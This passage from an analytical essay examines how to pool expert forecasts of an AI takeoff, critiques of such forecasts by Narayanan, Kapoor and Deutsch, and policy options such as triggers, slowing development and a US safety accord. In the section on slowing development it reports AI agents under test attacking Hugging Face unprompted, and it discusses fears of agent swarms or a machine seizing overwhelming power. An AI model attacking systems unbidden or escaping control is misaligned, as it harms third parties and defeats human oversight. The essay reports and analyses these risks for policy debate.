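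Converting back gives 0.094/1.094, or about 8.6 per cent. The table shows what happens if the third expert becomes much more doubtful.

| Third expert's figure | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 23.5 per cent | 8.6 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 23.3 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 10 per cent |

The plain average is right if the reader thinks that exactly one expert has the correct picture of AI but doesn't know which one. The first expert might assume that AI research can accelerate without more chips, the second that it can't, and the third that language models will never do original research. Each picture then has a one-in-three chance of being correct, and the overall probability is the average of the three experts' estimates. Whether the third expert says 0.5 or 0.01 per cent hardly changes the result, because nearly all of the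 average comes from the other two estimates.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10 per cent from one expert and 1 per cent from another. The average is 5.5 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2 per cent. The post favours the average, which seems right for a reader who can't tell which expert to trust.

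The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts have considered one another's arguments and allowed for their own mistakes. A figure of 0.01 per cent then suggests that the third expert knows something important, and the pooled figure should fall a long way. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the reader pools the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose all three experts learn something that is three times as likely if a takeoff is coming as if it is not. Each expert's odds triple, and so do the pooled odds, which raises the pooled probability from 8.6 to 22 per cent.

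With a plain average, pooling the experts' probabilities and then updating on the news gives 48 per cent, while updating first and then pooling gives 36. Both routes give 48 if the reader also updates the weights. The first expert thought a takeoff likely, so the news was less surprising under that expert's view, which now deserves more than a third of the weight.

The geometric mean does somewhat better in tests on ordinary questions, though nobody can run such a test on takeoffs. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and found the geometric mean more accurate than the average or the median. It also did better in an informal test on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy by more than changing the formula did.

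For takeoff, the plain average seems easier to defend than the geometric mean. The studies of disagreement suggest that experts differ mainly over how AI works and what would cause what, so they are close to holding rival pictures. Very low figures also deserve suspicion. If the third expert allowed even a 5 per cent chance that their main argument was wrong, and would put a takeoff at 10 per cent in that case, that alone would raise their figure to 0.5 per cent. Someone who says 0.01 per cent has probably reported what the argument implies without allowing for a mistake in it. With the geometric mean, if one expert says exactly zero, the combined figure is zero whatever the others say.

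But the plain average gives enthusiasts a lot of influence. The first expert's 60 per cent contributes 20 of the 23.5 percentage points, so most of the result depends on an estimate that may be little more than a hunch.

### Experts who share sources

Neither formula accounts for where the experts got their information. Suppose everyone starts by giving a takeoff a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Two experts then each find a piece of evidence that triples the odds, and both report 25 per cent. Any average of their reports is also 25 per cent, which is correct if they found the same evidence. But if they found independent pieces of evidence, the reader should triple the odds twice, which gives 9 to 9, or 50 per cent.

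Some forecasting researchers correct for this by raising the pooled odds to a power above one, which moves the result away from 50 per cent. In this example the correction would lower the 25 per cent figure, when the evidence should raise it. The correction works only if people start from about even odds, and there's no agreed starting point for a takeoff.

With AI, overlap is the more common problem. Suppose five experts say 60 per cent because they all trust the same growth model, and a sixth, who has studied something else, says 10. The average is 52 per cent. If the five are really reporting one piece of evidence, it is fairer to count them once, which gives 35. They may deserve somewhat more weight if each checked the model separately, because five checks are more likely to catch an error than one. Several researchers behind the main papers on growth models have written together and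 use one another's estimates, so counting each paper as a separate vote would count some of the same evidence more than once.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than pick a side between short and long timelines. He says too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. Anyone that confident would be giving their peers very little chance of seeing things more clearly, when by his account this happens about half the time.

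Many experts also give wide ranges, which most people would not guess from a median alone. Kokotajlo, who is known for very short timelines, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

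Ord thinks people sometimes seem to disagree because they are describing different parts of similar forecasts. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty. On Ord's own forecast, both are right. He suggests that a reader could reasonably mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Their medians were far apart, but their ranges overlapped considerably. Mixing the forecasts means taking a plain average of their probabilities for each year.

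Even a broad forecast implies a probability for any particular period. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A forecast spread evenly over the next hundred years would also be broad, but would imply only a one-in-twenty chance over the same period. Expert disagreement is a reason to be unsure, but it doesn't determine which of these forecasts to adopt.

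A more serious objection to drawing on a broad range of views is that, if one side has found a decisive argument, a reader who keeps averaging it with weaker ones discards the best evidence available. Kelly makes much the same criticism of giving equal weight to each side.

Ord's essay suggests the reply that finding an argument convincing is only a weak sign that it's correct, because the experts come from different fields and rely on evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. A broad forecast can also respond to arguments. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to one camp that gives AGI by 2032 a 70 per cent chance and another that gives it 10 per cent. The average is 40 per cent. If a new argument makes the first camp four times as likely to be right as the second, the average rises to 58 per cent. An old argument that both camps know well should move the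 reader much less.

This advice is good for most readers but less suited to researchers. If every expert reported only the pooled opinion, the pool would no longer contain any independent judgement. Experts can avoid this by publishing two figures, one based on their own reasoning and one that also accounts for everyone else's.

### Whether the numbers are worth pooling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some forecasts are so poorly grounded that pooling them can't make them reliable. They argue this in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which is about human extinction, though parts of it also apply to takeoff.

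Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids with a physical model and the observed frequency of small impacts. A forecaster without either can point to a record of accurate predictions. They argue that extinction from AI has no useful reference class or tested model, and that nobody's record shows skill at predicting anything like it.

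Forecasters' track records are especially unhelpful for rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably with the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. They also doubt that pooling forecasts improves such estimates, because most of the forecasters may share the same biases. For example, people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

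Their argument is weaker against forecasts of a takeoff. A forecaster's inability to give probabilities below 1 per cent matters little when the disputed figures are 10 and 60 per cent. A takeoff has no close precedent and nobody has tested the growth models on one, but it would come after milestones whose forecasts can be checked within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast such milestones and build a meaningful track record.

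Narayanan and Kapoor warn, however, that the milestones may not mean much. More than 1,300 Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams. The two researchers agreed with the forecast but thought exam results revealed little about whether AI could replace workers.

Forecasts without numbers still involve guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast, but vaguer than a number. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk reliably. Numbers can also mislead, as when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15 per cent. A pooled figure for takeoff is more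 useful with the reasons for it. For the three experts above, "9 to 24 per cent, depending on how far we trust the most sceptical one" is more informative than "23.5 per cent".

### Prediction and prophecy

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that better evidence could one day make these forecasts reliable. Deutsch's objection is more fundamental. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they understand the orbits of the Earth and Moon. Claims about next century's discoveries are prophecy, by the same argument from Popper that Hall uses against *AI 2027*.

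Deutsch thinks probabilities don't help. Someone playing Russian roulette doesn't know whether the gun will fire, but does know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. But nobody can list the possible outcomes for civilisation, because they depend on future knowledge. He writes that people in 1900 hadn't conceived of the internet, so they didn't consider it unlikely.

Deutsch has also argued against the Bayesian philosophy of science, which holds that science aims to raise the probability of true theories. Suppose the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun scored 0.9 on whatever scientists want from a theory. If that score were a probability, the theory's denial would have to score 0.1. But "fusion does not power the sun" explains nothing, so it should score zero. This is a good reason not to rate explanations by their probability, but it doesn't apply to "AGI will exist by 2040",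 which is a claim about an event, not an explanation.

The roulette argument is harder to answer. Deutsch is right that nobody knows of a physical chance of takeoff like the one-in-six chance that the gun fires. But a probability can also describe how someone would bet, given what they know. A person might pay 30 pence for a ticket worth £1 if a takeoff happens by 2035, and 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.10 and get back only £1 whatever happens. They can avoid this guaranteed loss without a theory of AGI, by making sure the two prices don't add up to more than £1.

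Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be badly wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare many forecasts with events. Forecasters have already tried this with events that depend on new knowledge. The 2022 tournament produced low probabilities for olympiad gold by 2025, and these were poor forecasts of what researchers would learn to do. That supports Deutsch's distrust of such numbers, but it also implies that the numbers mean something, since a meaningless number couldn't be a poor forecast.

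### Whether Deutsch's argument makes AGI unlikely soon

If the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can foresee that the missing idea will take a long time to arrive. In the 2024 interview with Naval, Deutsch said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, and that would include proving that it's far away. He also guessed that he could write an AGI on the computer he already owns if he knew how. If he's right, a shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily delay AGI once somebody had the idea.

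If Deutsch has correctly explained why present methods can't produce AGI, scaling them up won't produce it either. Somebody could still find the missing idea, but his argument doesn't indicate how likely that is. Suppose a reader gives Deutsch a 40 per cent chance of being right about present methods, and would put AGI by 2040 at 50 per cent if he's wrong. The chance that he's wrong and AGI arrives by 2040 is then 30 per cent (0.6 × 50). The chance that he's right and AGI still arrives by 2040 could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

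People who cite Deutsch as a reason to expect AGI to arrive late are treating that unknown chance as close to zero, and they need some other reason to do so.

Deutsch sees no sign of AGI, but he doesn't give a probability, so it would be a mistake to record his view as 0.01 per cent when pooling it with other people's. If the third expert in the example shared Deutsch's reasons and also declined to give a number, only 60 and 10 per cent would be left to pool. The plain average would then be 35 per cent instead of 23.3, and the geometric mean of odds would give 29 per cent instead of 2.5.

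## What governments and the public should do while experts disagree

A government can act before it knows whether a takeoff is coming. It has to judge whether the benefits of a particular measure outweigh its downsides, and people with very different forecasts can often agree about that. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem with military planning. Defence officials disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one because it's plausible and would be disastrous.

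### When a measure is worth its cost

One simple rule is to act if:

p × f × L > c

Here p is the chance of the harm, f is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the measure. If f is 0.2, L is 100 and c is 1, acting is worthwhile when p is above 5 per cent (1 ÷ (0.2 × 100)).

The plain average of the three imaginary experts' takeoff forecasts was 23.5 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds gave 8.6 per cent. If every takeoff caused the harm, the measure would be worth its cost at either figure, so a government could adopt it without deciding which formula is better. When one expert became far more doubtful, the geometric mean fell to 2.5 per cent, which would be too low to justify the cost.

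Some takeoffs might do no harm, though, and if only half were harmful, the 8.6 per cent would fall to 4.3, just below the threshold. The value of f matters as much as p. If the measure prevented only 5 per cent of the harm, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. Sarma and colleagues note that an official can learn little from a 20 per cent forecast about whether any given action would change it. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different policy. A measure could even make the harm more likely, for example by holding back a careful company while a careless one takes the lead.

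The rule is also unreliable when L is enormous. If someone counts human extinction as a loss of a trillion, a probability too small to estimate can justify almost any measure. The rule works best for measures of moderate cost, where a plausible range for p falls clearly on one side of the threshold.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

A government needs a lower probability of harm to justify a measure it can cancel. Suppose the cost of 1 is spread evenly over five years, and after one year the government learns whether the harm is coming. If it isn't, the government cancels the measure, having spent 0.2. The threshold drops from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, so acting would be justified even at the lowest of the three pooled figures.

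The government could also do nothing until the evidence is clear. Waiting saves the whole cost if there turns out to be no danger, but gives no protection if the harm comes before the evidence. The table shows the expected benefit minus the expected cost, using the original figures for f, L and c.

| Chance of harm | Act now | Wait, if the warning always comes in time | Wait, if it comes in time 40 per cent of the time |
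|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 per cent | 3.70 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 8.6 per cent | 0.72 | 1.63 | 0.65 |
| 2.5 per cent | −0.50 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

At 8.6 per cent, waiting is better only if the warning would come in time in at least 44 per cent of cases. At 23.5 per cent, that threshold rises to 83 per cent.

Warning of a takeoff may come late. In the growth model, an accelerating path and a fading one look much alike for the first year. Ord writes in his essay for Forethought that the uncertainty probably won't resolve until events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

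The International AI Safety Report 2026, an intergovernmental evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The report considers it plausible that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at about its present pace, or accelerate sharply because AI speeds up AI research.

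### Hedging across early and late arrival

Ord thinks governments should prepare for both early and late arrival of AGI, with somewhat more effort on early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He illustrates this with Kokotajlo's forecast, which implies a 28 per cent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after, and 24 per cent after that. On this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-thirds chance of planning for the wrong one.

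Ord thinks most governments and universities do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while AI risk specialists may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. He used to think he didn't have time to write another book about these risks, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value. The same calculation applies to someone considering a doctorate or a change of career.

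Hedging is harder when a measure that helps in one case hurts in the other. Ord's example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They may preserve a US lead if transformative AI arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions may have helped it get ahead. A government can't avoid this problem by dividing its money between the two cases, because it still has to decide whether to allow the sales.

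### Measures that wait for a trigger

A government can decide now what it will do if AI reaches a stated level of ability. Sceptics can accept such a plan because it requires little action if they're right. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both triggers would need much more precise wording. If "several weeks" means 80 working hours and a 50 per cent success rate is enough, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon would have to double once more, which would take until January 2027 at the four-month rate. If the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the starting point is the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours, and the same rate would reach 80 hours in October 2027. The trigger for research is even vaguer. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent depends on what it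 counts as work that Claude "leads", and another company could count differently.

Somebody also has to decide whether AI has reached the trigger. Companies have the best data, but they also have an obvious interest in the answer. The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, a government evaluator, is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its staff have been reporting informally to the White House. If the president opposes slowing AI down, people may doubt a finding by the centre that the trigger hasn't been reached.

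Triggers suit some harms better than others. Sarma and colleagues think policies for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, since a government can still help people who have lost their jobs. They want security measures to respond to what AI can do. If a government waits for an attack with an engineered pathogen, it gets its warning only when the harm is already happening.

### Resilience under any timeline

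In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give priority to resilience, meaning measures that would limit the damage from AI whether or not it becomes superintelligent. Examples include early-warning systems and help for defenders who use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because one failure or theft could then affect everyone.

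A recent case shows the appeal of this approach. In December, America's National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The White House maintained that the companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Both can be right, because replacing encryption across a whole economy is slow and worth starting before attackers can break it. That reason for starting early doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

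However, Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption is a reason not to rely on resilience alone. If hospitals and electricity companies take decades to adopt new technology, they may adopt AI defences slowly too, while criminals, who have no procurement rules to follow, could adopt AI faster. Resilience also works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, so it would do less against a takeoff that gave one company or machine overwhelming power within months.

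### Slowing development

Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI itself, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes progress has been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

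He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do for bank supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

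The value of a pause depends partly on what researchers would do with the time. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But a similar objection may apply to a pause today if the next generation of AI fails in new ways.

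Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so on his forecast, a year's delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. He also fears that China could overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while the companies slow down. That would protect the American lead, but it also gives China a reason to distrust the proposal. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

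Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for laws that include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the plan too weak. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects mainly to falling behind or thinks the benefits of AI are worth the remaining danger. thezvi also doubts that companies are giving evaluators all the access they promised, since the companies have trade secrets to protect.

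A speed limit has an advantage over a pause because it restricts AI development only when progress is fast. If sceptics are right that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion, progress will rarely reach the limit, so the law will do little to hold back development. It will still apply if they're wrong, when it is most useful. But regulators would need a reliable measure of progress and would have to stop companies from hiding some of it.

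Two progressive members of Congress have proposed going further by prohibiting superintelligence altogether, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A ban needs a clear boundary, which may not exist. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see from a distance that their path enters the cloud, but they can't identify the step at which they enter it. A law would have to set a boundary anyway, perhaps a limit on computing power, and would then prohibit some harmless systems and permit some dangerous ones.

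### Deutsch's alternative

Deutsch would rely on the growth of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he rejects the precautionary rule of avoiding anything not known to be safe. He argues that some dangers will always be unforeseen, and that a society can deal with them only if it has the wealth and knowledge to solve new problems. Slowing science would leave society with less wealth and knowledge.

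Deutsch recommends giving AGIs full human rights and including them in the same culture as everyone else. He writes that this is how the "feared robot apocalypse will be avoided". Courts could fine an AGI that broke the law, which would reduce the hardware available to it. He considers an enslaved AGI a weapon that civilisation's enemies could use.

Deutsch doesn't want rights for today's AI, since he thinks giving Siri humiliating tasks does it no harm. A government that followed his advice would therefore have to recognise an AGI when one appeared. He expects that we'll know it when we see it, but a language model can imitate a person well enough to fool many people. It could be a serious mistake to grant rights and property to a machine that only seemed to be a person, or to enslave one that really was a person. His proposal also conflicts with most safety plans. It's sensible engineering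 for evaluators to read a tool's private reasoning and shut it down if they dislike the results, but doing the same to a person would be close to tyranny.

Deutsch's faith in correcting mistakes assumes there will be time to correct them. That assumption is reasonable for most technologies, but much less so for a takeoff lasting months, which Deutsch doesn't expect. Amodei also wants to solve the problem with knowledge, and argues for slowing AI so that knowledge about safety can catch up with it.

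The two positions overlap in one respect. Following Popper, Deutsch judges political institutions by how easily people can remove bad rulers and policies without violence. This standard favours measures with an expiry date and published reasons over permanent controls, and that preference is sound whatever someone thinks of his views on AI.

### What the United States has done

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so the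 companies could pass different audits.

The White House has since added dates. CNA reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps are cheap and would be useful under almost any forecast, which is probably part of why everyone signed. But they don't limit how fast AI improves, so they would do little about a takeoff that the companies' own controls failed to detect.

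Trump has refused to slow AI down. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he sees the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, and encourages "self-policing". Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a serious argument, since slowing down alone could let a rival develop a decisive technology first, but it assumes that AI will be decisive. A short delay won't lose much if AI only speeds research up a little. And if a few months' lead could decide the balance of power, AI would be powerful enough that losing control of it would be a disaster for the winner too.

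Congress may take a different approach. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't show that voters expect a takeoff, because people also have local reasons to object to data centres. Democrats also lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump.

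Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor, would also let regulators limit how fast a company's AI improves and require human oversight of AI research. The power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. In that time, time horizons would grow about 23-fold if they kept doubling every four months, and about sixfold if they doubled every seven. Congress therefore faces the evidence dilemma when it decides how soon a law should take effect, because an earlier date would leave less time to write good standards.

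### Talking about the disagreement in public

A useful forecast includes the event, the date, the range and the forecaster's name. AP reports that Amodei gave a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That conveys his concern, but without a specific event or date, nobody can compare it with another estimate or check it later. A clearer example would be: "In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord gave an even chance that by 2038 AI will be able to take over the world and will have doubled the pace of science. His 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred."

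The range matters because many people mistake a median for a deadline. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away when Ord wrote, and Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as three to five. A better summary would be that AGI could arrive any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord expects some people to dismiss all warnings about AI when 2027 passes without the events of *AI 2027*, though the scenario was meant as an illustration.

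Officials can also mistake the view of some experts for the view of the whole field. In May 2023 many prominent researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had called on the world to act. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as a consensus when experts were deeply divided. Quoting only LeCun or Deutsch would be just as misleading in the other direction.

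Official wording can add to the confusion. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard. People who read a government notice about an ordinary chatbot could therefore think the takeoff has already happened.

In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of conflict between experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, such as making the science seem less credible. Numerical ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects. Few of the experiments concerned anything like AGI, but the results suggest that journalists should give the range of estimates and explain what the experts disagree about, instead of just saying that they disagree.

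Expert disagreement also doesn't mean there's no risk. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because the experts think it may well not erupt. Suppose the 20 per cent is an average, and half the geologists said 40 per cent while the other half said zero. The mayor would still have good reason to plan an evacuation route, even before finding out which half was right.
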